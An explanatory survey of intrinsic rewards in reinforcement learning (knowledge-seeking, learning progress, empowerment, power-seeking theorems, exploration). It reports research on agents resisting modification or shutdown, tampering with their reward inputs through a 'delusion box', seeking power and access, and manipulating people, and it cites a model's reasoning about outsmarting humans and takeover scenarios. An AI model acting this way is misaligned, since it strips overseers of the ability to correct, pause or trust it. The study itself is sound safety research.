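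Both versions are asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable world, meaning that the value of what the agent does, measured by its own formula, approaches that of the best available plan over time. For the entropy-seeking agent, this result depends on the world being deterministic. In a world without chance, an agent can fail to predict something only because it is ignorant, so seeking the unpredictable amounts to seeking knowledge. In a world with a fair coin, the agent can keep seeking unpredictable flips without gaining knowledge. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore introduced the information-seeking version and showed that it does not treat noise as information. In deterministic worlds, the information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which AIXI in general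 does not.

An entropy-seeking agent can go wrong even without noise if its probabilities do not add up to 1. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible worlds and two actions. One action would reveal which world the agent is in but has a 90% chance of ending the world, while the other reveals nothing and has a 50% chance of ending it. The agent values the revealing action at 0.43 bits and the useless one at 0.5, so it picks the useless one. It mistakes the chance of the world ending for something to be learned, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes the error.

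These guarantees hold in the limit of infinite time, with no bound on the time required. Leike and Hutter also proved that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker by repeatedly improving its guesses about what to do, though nobody could tell when a guess was good enough.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides (2016) programmed rough versions of these agents that run in a web browser for *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues reported further experiments with agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. The agents could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile was a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four, and the agents lost one point for each step and ten for each bump into a wall. They planned six steps ahead, and each result was an average of 50 runs.

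Some agents knew the map except for the location of the dispenser. Since it could be on any of 100 tiles, they could learn at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Once an information-seeking agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser, because the only thing they still couldn't predict was whether it would give a reward on the next step. In the thesis, they collected more points than an agent that was trying to collect them, and Aslanides had no good explanation for this.

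Other agents did not know where the walls were, how many dispensers the maze held or how often each one dispensed a reward. Among these, the information-seeking agent explored far more than the entropy-seeking ones. In one run it came across the dispenser early, walked away from it and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still learning a little from tiles it had already visited, since a tile that had never dispensed a reward might still do so. The thesis also describes a maze with a tile that emitted random observations. The entropy-seeking agents fixated on the tile and did not explore, while the information-seeking agent explored as usual.

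These results agree with the theory, but they come from tiny worlds in which the experimenters could supply a suitable list of hypotheses. Such a list grows quickly with the size of the world. A 6-by-6 maze with only two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store individually. A large neural network has no explicit list at all, so rewarding it for information gain requires estimating that gain some other way.

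### Agents that can falsify their own inputs

A sufficiently capable agent might tamper with its own sensors, or with the hardware that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), modeled this possibility with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to replace the incoming signals. They asked what four ideal agents with different goals would do with it.

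An RL agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Before doing so it has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be that confidence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since even without a box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

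P > 1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.5, that happens when it is two-thirds sure. GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel.

A goal-seeking agent whose goal is a condition on its observations would program the box to show it observations that meet the condition, as long as that is quicker than achieving the goal without the box. A prediction-seeking agent, which earns reward for each correct forecast, would program the box to show it something easy to forecast. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from the box, because output it programmed itself cannot rule out any hypothesis about the world the box hides. It would therefore go back to observing the world directly.

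Each case depends on whether the agent can get what it seeks by choosing its own inputs. It can fake a reward or a sign of success, or make its inputs easy to predict, but it cannot learn something by writing down the answer for itself to read.

Ring and Orseau present these as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The statement about knowledge strictly covers only an agent that already knows how its world works, though they expect a learning agent to behave in much the same way. Their knowledge-seeker is also entropy-seeking. If the box could produce genuinely random pictures, it would become another noisy television, and this agent would have a reason to use it, while an information-seeking agent would not.

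Goals other than knowledge can also resist the delusion box. The other three agents have goals defined on their inputs, which the box can alter. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining goals on the agent's model of the world instead. If its model is accurate, an agent that wants there to be a cup of coffee on the desk gains nothing from a picture of one. If its model is inaccurate, it has the simpler problem of misjudging what is around it, which may still be dangerous.

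Aslanides's thesis includes a small example of the delusion problem. A reward-seeking agent was looking for the dispenser when a tile that would modify the agent came within its six-step planning range. The agent abandoned the search and went to the tile. From then on, every observation gave it the maximum reward, and it stopped doing anything useful.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it was the only one of the four that behaved as its designers intended. That is a narrow standard, since an agent that cannot satisfy itself with illusions has to keep dealing with the real world, including the people in it.

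### Staying intact

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. This makes the agent mortal, in the sense that the environment could turn it into one that no longer pursues its goal. For comparison, they added a survival agent, which earns 1 for each step on which its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau argue, for a simple case, that an RL agent with a delusion box behaves just like the survival agent. The box already gives it the maximum reward on every step, so all it can lose is the program that keeps the box running. In this case, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. The box falsifies the reward but lets other information through, so the agent can watch for danger while it collects the false reward. Ring and Orseau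 think the conclusion holds more widely. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and could make a place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

A knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its program, because it could learn nothing if it were changed into a much simpler agent. But if it only hid from threats, it would soon run out of things to learn. Survival is an instrumental goal for this agent, and Ring and Orseau expect it to become more timid under the threat of modification but still to explore. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 similarly wants both to learn and to avoid shutdown, and on this argument the first desire would explain the second.

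The survival agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose that pressing a certain button at first deletes the agent's program for one step. After enough bad experiences, the agent stops pressing the button for good, so it never finds out if the button later becomes harmless or even useful.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Some agents cannot stop pressing the button because their designers have required them to be thorough. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed, in any world a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they are in. The guarantee sounds modest because it holds whatever mistakes the agent has already made. An agent that has fallen down a well still meets it by doing the best it can from there.

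Cohen and colleagues first proved that such an agent must try everything. More precisely, if a recognizable situation keeps coming up for ever, the agent will carry out every computable plan in that situation infinitely often. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only nine times, although the situation keeps coming up.
2. Imagine another world that matches the real one exactly, except that a tenth try would bring the maximum reward for ever.
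3. The agent never makes a tenth try, so the two worlds look the same to it and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined world it passes up the maximum reward every time the situation recurs. It never gets close to the best possible result there, which breaks the guarantee.

If each try of some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It will make infinitely many tries, so it is certain to be destroyed unless it reaches a point where nothing it can recognize and do has a real chance of destroying it. For an agent that operates in the real world, reaching that point would mean losing most of what it could once do, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

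The argument depends mostly on the guarantee, which covers every computable world, including absurd ones. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent with the guarantee would have to settle the question. The proof also assumes that there is no way to get nearly maximal rewards for ever in the real world, since an agent that had found one could reasonably stop looking. The known agents with the guarantee try everything even without that assumption.

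The theorem applies to any event, not only to the agent's own destruction. If an agent with the guarantee keeps having a chance to cause a fire in somebody else's building, it will sooner or later cause one.

Two of the three main agents known to have a guarantee of this kind explore in the same way as the information-seeking agent. BayesExp, for instance, pursues reward until the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and then explores for a while. But Orseau and colleagues reported that the pure information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. These results are compatible because a trap ends learning, which gives an agent that seeks only knowledge a reason to avoid the traps it can foresee. An agent with the guarantee has to test even the plans it expects to be fatal. The danger in the theorem therefore comes from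 the demand for thoroughness, which a wish to learn doesn't create by itself.

AIXI has no such guarantee, and it may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ or a gamble that gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 ever after. The agent starts out believing there is an even chance that the moment will never come. Trying the gamble once at the start has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying, so it is worthwhile. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the gamble will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stays with the safe action. It may be wrong, but Cohen and colleagues think its behaviour is reasonable.

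They also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. To explore, it lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose the action, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that it defers less and less often. Its safety then depends on the mentor's judgement, which may be good enough if the mentor is a pilot or a surgeon.

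### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber found a way to reward learning that doesn't need a list of hypotheses. In papers from 1991 onwards he argued that an agent should earn reward for improvement, meaning a fall in its prediction error as a result of learning. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he expressed this in terms of compression, because anything that makes data more predictable also lets a program store it in fewer bits:

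reward = bits the old model needs to store the agent's history − bits the improved model needs to store the same history

An agent that has seen a thousand numbers might store them one by one in 10,000 bits. If it then notices that they are the square numbers in order, it can replace the list with a 100-bit rule. It gets a one-time reward of 9,900 bits for the discovery, and almost none for seeing more square numbers.

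Surprise and learning progress respond differently to the same experiences:

| Experience | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| A dark, silent room | None | None |
| Random static | High for ever | None |
| A pattern the agent can work out | High, then falls | High while it is learning, then none |
| A pattern far beyond the agent | High for ever | None for now |

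An agent rewarded for progress is drawn to things that it doesn't understand yet but could. The weak point is subjects that need long preparation before anything improves, because an agent that measures progress over short periods may give up just before it starts to improve. Measuring progress also takes extra computation, because the old and new models both have to be tested on the same data. If the reward covers the agent's whole history, it gains little by forgetting things and learning them again, because forgetting loses about as much reward as relearning earns.

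Information gain and learning progress are closely related. For an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, both are zero for flips of a coin it knows to be fair. In 1995, Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used information gain as the reward for an RL agent.

### Information gain for search agents

Information gain has come back into use with language models that look things up before they answer. A model may run several searches, but outcome training gives it a single score at the end, which doesn't distinguish the helpful searches from the useless ones. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores each search individually.

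The method estimates the model's beliefs by sampling. The model answers a question several times without evidence and several times with search results. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The method treats each group's share of the probability as the model's belief in that answer. A useful search should concentrate the probability in fewer groups.

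Hu and colleagues first define the reward as the fall in entropy. In theory, the gains from successive searches then add up to the total fall in uncertainty, so an agent cannot earn more by repeatedly losing and regaining certainty. Potential-based shaping has the same safeguard, and here the model's certainty is the potential. But entropy measures only how certain the model is. If a misleading web page takes a model from even odds to 95% confidence in the wrong answer, its entropy falls by 0.71 bits and the reward goes up.

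They therefore train on a different quantity:

reward = log P(correct answer, with the evidence) − log P(correct answer, without it)

The misleading page now receives a penalty of 3.3 bits, while a page that raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60% receives a reward of 1.6 bits. The reward compares each search with having no evidence, rather than with the previous search, so the rewards for individual searches no longer strictly add up to the total gain. Hu and colleagues combine this reward with one for getting the final answer right, and report average improvements of up to 5.4% over strong search-based methods.

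This is very different from Orseau's agent. The trainer has to know the correct answer in advance, and the model gets no reward for discovering something interesting on a page about another subject. The reward is much closer to one for evidence useful for the task than to the reward for knowledge that its name suggests.

### Problems of the right difficulty

Absolute Zero, a training method that Andrew Zhao, Yiran Wu, Yang Yue and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model make up its own problems. The same model acts as a proposer, which writes short programming puzzles, and a solver, which attempts them. The solver has to work out what a program returns, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer checks the answers by running the code, so nobody has to mark them.

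The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts:

proposer's reward = 1 − share of attempts solved, or 0 if every attempt fails

If the solver attempts a puzzle eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 when one attempt succeeds and 0.5 when four do. It receives no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. As the solver improves, earlier puzzles stop producing a reward, so the proposer has to write harder ones.

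This resembles learning progress, since neither rewards tasks that are trivial or impossible. But the proposer's reward measures difficulty, not whether the solver learned anything from the puzzle. A long calculation in which the solver keeps making slips could earn as much reward as a puzzle that teaches it a new method. The approach still worked well in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that two 7-billion-parameter models improved by about 11 and 15 percentage points on mathematics tests, although all their training puzzles were about code.

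Zhao and colleagues also report a worrying output, which they call an "uh-oh moment". While composing a puzzle, a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers think that systems of this kind will still need oversight. Outsmarting machines is close to the proposer's job, which was to write puzzles that a model would usually get wrong. The reward had nothing to do with humans, so the mention of them probably comes more from the text the model was trained on. One passage of reasoning can't show whether the model had any such aim outside the puzzle.

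## Empowerment: rewarding the ability to affect the world

In the takeover stories, Agent-4 and Sable come to want influence and skill as well as knowledge. Rewards for novelty or information don't cover influence or skill, but RL researchers have a separate reward for capability, called empowerment. The idea comes from psychology and predates the mathematics.

According to the textbook page *competence motivation*, the dominant theory of motivation in the 1930s and 1940s was Clark Hull's, which explained motivation as the reduction of uncomfortable states such as hunger and thirst. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed a further motive, to affect one's surroundings and become competent at dealing with them. He called it effectance motivation. A well-fed baby who keeps banging a spoon on the table would be an example.

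### Counting what an agent can bring about

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv found a way to put a number on something like this. They treated the world as a communication line. The agent's actions go in at one end, and what the agent observes some steps later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, the largest number of bits that the agent's choice of actions could send through it:

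empowerment = maximum over ways of choosing actions of [H(later observation) − H(later observation, given the actions)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if the agent can bring about many different results. The second term subtracts the variation due to chance. In a world without chance, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach.

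Suppose an agent on a grid sees only its own position and can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
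| Frozen by someone | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent rewarded for empowerment works out this number for each place it could go next and moves to the place with the highest, so it leaves the corner and stays in the open. It is rewarded for being able to reach the 13 cells, even if it never visits them.

Tools can also raise empowerment. If the agent had a remote control that switched a lamp on and off, and could see the lamp, it could bring about 18 different results in two steps (13 positions with the lamp unchanged and 5 with it switched), which is 4.17 bits. If it couldn't see the lamp, the remote control would add nothing. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes how Klyubin's team found the same pattern with a box in the middle of a grid. When the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment was highest near the box. When the agent could push it but not see it,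 every cell had the same empowerment. A box that could not move lowered the empowerment of the cells around it because it blocked the agent's way.

A switched-off agent has no empowerment, so an agent rewarded for empowerment avoids being switched off, even though nobody wrote survival into the reward. Salge and colleagues call this a natural drive for death aversion. Even a risk of being frozen lowers empowerment. If a person will freeze the agent half the time before it can move, and the agent can tell when this has happened, its one-step empowerment in the open falls by half, from 2.32 bits to 1.16. Escaping that person or breaking the freezing device would restore the lost 1.16 bits.

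Randomness that the agent can't control adds no empowerment. The television that trapped the curious agents showed static that no action could change, so it would add none. A remote control that switched to one of 16 channels at random would add at most 1 bit, since the agent could only press the button or leave it alone. If the agent could choose the channel, the television would add 4 bits.

### Staying put with many options

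Empowerment is not a form of curiosity, though both are listed as intrinsic rewards. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a highly empowered position is perfectly satisfied even if it knows little about the rest of its world. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that such an agent could stay in a small area where it can switch among many states. An agent rewarded only for empowerment might therefore look something up only when the answer would give it more options.

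How strongly an empowerment-seeking agent prefers some places to others depends on how far ahead it plans. In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46. But if the agent planned 100 steps ahead, it could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be about 6.64 bits everywhere and it would have no reason to prefer any place. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". It suggests that a drive for empowerment can be satisfied as long as the agent's senses, actions and planning range stay the same. A better sensor or a new tool raises the maximum, and a capable agent in the real world might be able to get both.

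### Estimating empowerment at scale

Counting outcomes works only in small worlds. With five actions, there are 3,125 possible five-step sequences and nearly 10 million ten-step sequences. If outcomes are partly random, an algorithm also has to search for the best way of choosing among the sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judged the standard algorithm too slow for a working robot. For continuous movements, exact solutions exist only in a few special cases, according to *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020).

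Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende suggested a way round this in 2015. A neural network looks at where the agent started and where it ended up, and guesses what it did in between. If the network guesses well, the actions must have left a clear mark on the world. Its success sets a lower limit on the number of bits that get through:

bits getting through ≥ H(actions) + average of log₂(probability the network gave to the actions actually taken)

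If the agent is equally likely to pick any of 16 action sequences, H is 4 bits. If the network always gives the right sequence a probability of one half, the average base-2 logarithm of that probability is −1, so at least 3 bits of information get through. A poor network makes the estimate too low but never too high.

Skill discovery uses almost the same calculation to teach an agent new behaviors. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave the agent a number at the start of each attempt, representing a skill it had yet to learn. A second network predicted the number from the states the agent visited, and the agent earned reward when the prediction was right. With eight skills, the reward is 3 bits if the network is certain of the right one, 2 bits if it is 50% sure, and zero if it guesses blindly. As Viteri and colleagues note, the method also rewards randomness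 in the agent's actions, which keeps each skill from being needlessly rigid.

In simulated robots, this reward alone produced skills such as walking and jumping. On several standard tasks, one of the learned skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) explains that such skills can be used to estimate empowerment even if they are not the policies that maximize it. An empowerment reward sends the agent to places where it could do many things, while a diversity reward makes it practise doing them.

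### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In AI takeover stories, the worry is that an agent would seek power because power is useful for some quite different goal, not because it was given an empowerment reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this worry.

They define POWER, in capitals, as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

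POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [best achievable total reward from s − reward at s]

The fraction turns the total into an average per step. Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off can only stay off, so its POWER is ½, the average value of one draw. An agent that can choose between two places to stay for good has a POWER of ⅔, the average value of the higher of two draws, and with three places it would have ¾.

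POWER and empowerment both reward having options. But empowerment depends on an arbitrarily chosen number of steps, and in some worlds it rises and falls as that number alternates between odd and even. POWER uses the discount factor, so options the agent can reach soon count for more.

The main theorems concern which actions are best for most goals. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. The four possible endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of these, and staying on is better in the other 18. Whenever being switched off is best, swapping its reward with a room's makes staying on best. Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of swapping works whenever the larger set of endings contains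 a copy of the smaller one, whatever the starting rewards. In Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by staying alive, so avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, most of which look nothing like the game's real score.

"Most" here means most ways of distributing the rewards over the states, with each way counted equally. Designers don't choose reward functions at random. They could give the highest reward to being switched off, and an optimal agent would switch itself off. Turner and colleagues accept this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

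The theorems also don't show that an optimal agent always takes the road with more POWER. In one example, one road leads to three destinations, and another leads directly to two of them. The first road has a POWER of ¾ and the second ⅔. But in two cases out of three, the best destination is one of the two on the second road, which makes the first road a detour.

More important for the stories, the theorems describe optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can see completely, and do not show which goals training produces. Trained networks are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the POWER results to nearly optimal policies, but the extension applies only to networks that get that close. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results are more likely to predict what real agents do if the agents have a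 chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that very far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

Early tests of language models don't show a steady rise in power-seeking with training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo-3 at successive stages of training, using a benchmark for behaviour such as self-preservation and gathering resources. The model showed such behaviour in 25.0% of cases before reinforcement learning, 46.1% about 200 steps into it and 11.8% at the end. The judges that scored the answers agreed only moderately, so the fall is more reliable than the exact figures. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) had leading models run a simulated Linux system and estimated that they sought power in between 0 and about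 5% of cases, depending on the model. Its method detected power-seeking every time the models were told to seek power.

### Using power and keeping it

An agent that seeks power only as a means will give it up when that serves its goal. If it wants to settle in one of the three rooms, it will walk in and let the door lock behind it, although its empowerment then drops to zero. An agent that values empowerment for its own sake doesn't want to reach any of the rooms, so it stays in the corridor as long as it can.

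An agent that keeps its options open to reach a goal might behave for years like one that values options for their own sake, just as someone saving for a house and a miser both save money. A test to tell them apart would have to offer the agent its goal in exchange for giving up its options. The Turner theorems give a reason to expect agents to keep their options open, but they don't address whether training leads agents to start valuing options for their own sake.

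Learning adds to an agent's power even when nothing else changes. Turner and colleagues also define POWER relative to the policies an agent knows how to carry out. In one of their examples, an agent that knows nothing about its world has a POWER of ½ with random rewards. This rises to ¾ once it knows how to reach three of the five possible endings, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. An AI that wanted power, as a means or as an end, would thus have a reason to study, and people watching it could easily mistake this for curiosity.

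### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Language models learn mostly from text, without a world that responds to what they do. The classic empowerment reward therefore does not apply to them directly, as *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) notes. But it can apply to agents that use websites and other tools. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built EELMA to estimate the empowerment of such agents.

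EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is the information the agent's actual choices carry about the future, rather than the most they could carry. An agent that stands in the open and always goes north has an empowerment of 2.32 bits one step ahead, but an effective empowerment of zero. EELMA trains one network to pick out, from many later screens, the one that followed the current screen. A second network does the same but is also given the agent's action, and the estimate is how much better it does than the first.

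Song and colleagues tested EELMA on a grid and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate empowerment exactly. Its estimates ranked states much as the exact values did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Agents with higher estimated empowerment also tended to do better at their tasks. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the puzzle.

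They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Empowerment scores and task performance rose together on three of the four kinds of site (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but not on the shopping site, possibly because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. Across all WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored well on the imitation Reddit while failing its tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it left for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Scores were also misleading on part of τ-bench, a customer-service test. On airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher (0.59, 0.71 and 0.74). On retail tasks, which all three versions nearly always failed, smaller versions scored higher because they made up tool calls and got a different error message each time.

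An inherent weakness of effective empowerment is that it shows that an agent's actions make a difference, but not that the agent has a purpose in taking them. An agent that moves at random on the grid has an effective empowerment of 2.32 bits one step ahead, the maximum possible, because each move has its own visible result.

Song and colleagues also used EELMA to look for moments when an agent gains access. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could work. GPT-4o, given a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the approximation can.) EELMA produced this result without any information that logging in mattered, so it could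 plausibly help detect agents that acquire more access than they should. However, it would give the same signal for an agent that was supposed to log in, as this one was.

### Empowering people instead

Some researchers instead want an AI to increase what a person can do. The appeal is that the assistant needn't guess the person's goals, since having more options helps with most of them. Training an AI on people's approval may not be enough to protect their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, and sampled 32 replies to each. A preference model, which scores replies as a stand-in for human approval during training, sometimes favoured a disempowering reply when others were available.

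*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Writing easily predicted code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For each training example, the method picks the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation. The training data were attempts by another model, Gemma 3, at 4,138 programming problems.

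In a simulation with Gemma 3 as the programmer, this raised the rate of correct solutions by an average of 192% over assistants trained to suggest text of a set length. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who tried both the trained assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
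| People who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few participants that could easily be chance. The study supports designing assistants to stop at the right point. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal, because the method never measures what the programmer can do. It uses the predictability of the text as a rough upper limit on the influence of the next word, and predictability alone might explain the result. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be "a general power-seeking agent".

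When an assistant's actions affect more than one person, someone has to decide whose empowerment counts. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one person on a grid while another was nearby. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids. Agents that each maximize their own empowerment can get into similar conflicts, although Salge and colleagues describe cases in which all of them gain empowerment.

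Counting options has other limits as a measure of what is good for people. Most people would rather have one good job offer than ten bad ones. The original measure also fixes every move in advance, but people react to events as they happen, so *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) counts what a person could do by responding to them. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the original measure ignores people's limited ability to reason, whether they reach their goals, and how to add up the power of several people. It proposes a replacement that uses a model of how people actually behave.

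Even an AI with a better measure might not let people stop it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) examines an AI that tries, without pushing to extremes, to increase the total long-term power of all humans. Such an AI would have good reasons to offer people a manageable number of options and to adapt to their mistakes. It might also manipulate their beliefs, or sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed, if it calculated that this would leave people with more power overall. The paper leaves open whether that would be a fault, since people would gain power by the AI's own measure. But they would lose the power to pause the AI and would have to trust that it had counted that loss correctly.

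## How exploration arises when only results are rewarded

An agent rewarded only for its task, with no bonus for novelty, information or empowerment, may still have a reason to explore, because what it learns early can raise its score later. This is the basis for the claim in the takeover stories that training for results reinforces the habit of seeking knowledge. We can calculate when exploring raises the total reward, and experiments show how a neural network can learn to explore.

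### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent knows a method that succeeds on 60% of its tasks. A new method is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 20%. Its expected success rate is 55%, so an agent that cannot find out which rate is the true one should stick with the known method.

Now suppose that the agent can run a test that settles which it is. If the new method is the good one, the agent switches to it, and otherwise it stays where it was:

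expected success after the test = ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.75

The test raises expected success from 0.60 to 0.75. That difference is the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do on its goals by learning something before it acts. Over ten later tasks, the test adds an expected 1.5 successes, but it adds none if no task follows.

Tests also take time. If this one takes as long as a task, the agent gives up 0.60 expected successes to run it, so the agent breaks even with four tasks left and gains with five or more.

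The value of information differs from information gain, the reward that knowledge-seeking agents pursue. Suppose the new method succeeds either 55% or 20% of the time. A test that shows which rate is correct still provides one bit of information, as before. But the agent would use the known method whatever the result, so the value of the information is zero. An agent that cares only about results would skip the test, while one that values knowledge for its own sake would run it.

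### Exploring and exploiting

Often the agent can only learn about the new method by using it on real tasks. Researchers call this exploring, as opposed to exploiting, which means using the method that looks best so far. Trying the new method once lowers expected successes by 0.05, because the agent expects it to work 55% of the time and the known method 60%. If the try succeeds, the agent becomes about 82% sure that the new method is the good one and expects it to work 77% of the time. If the try fails, the new method's estimated success rate drops to 28% and the agent goes back to the known method. Averaged over both outcomes, the agent's expected success on each later task is 0.695 instead of 0.60.

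With ten tasks, an agent that tries the new method once and then commits to whichever looks better can expect 6.8 successes. An agent that always exploits never tries the new method and gets 6. The number of tasks also determines how good the known method has to be before exploring stops being worthwhile:

| Tasks in total | Try the new method first if the known one succeeds less than |
|---|---|
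| 1 | 55% of the time |
| 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 77% |

These figures assume a single try. An agent that kept revising its opinion could do a little better with ten or more tasks.

The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved a version in which later rewards count for less. His method gives each machine a score, now called the Gittins index, that combines its expected payoff with the value of what the agent would learn by playing it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) explains that always playing the machine with the highest index gives the best possible balance between exploring and exploiting.

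Other methods are easier to compute. One, called UCB1, scores each machine as follows:

score = average payoff so far + c × √(2 log t / n)

Here t is the number of plays so far on all machines, n is the number on this machine, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. The second term resembles the count bonus that agents receive for visiting unfamiliar rooms. But UCB1 uses it only to choose a machine and doesn't add it to the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to delay a payoff to collect bonuses. Another method, Thompson sampling, makes a random guess at each machine's rate, weighted by the evidence so far, and plays the machine with the highest guess.

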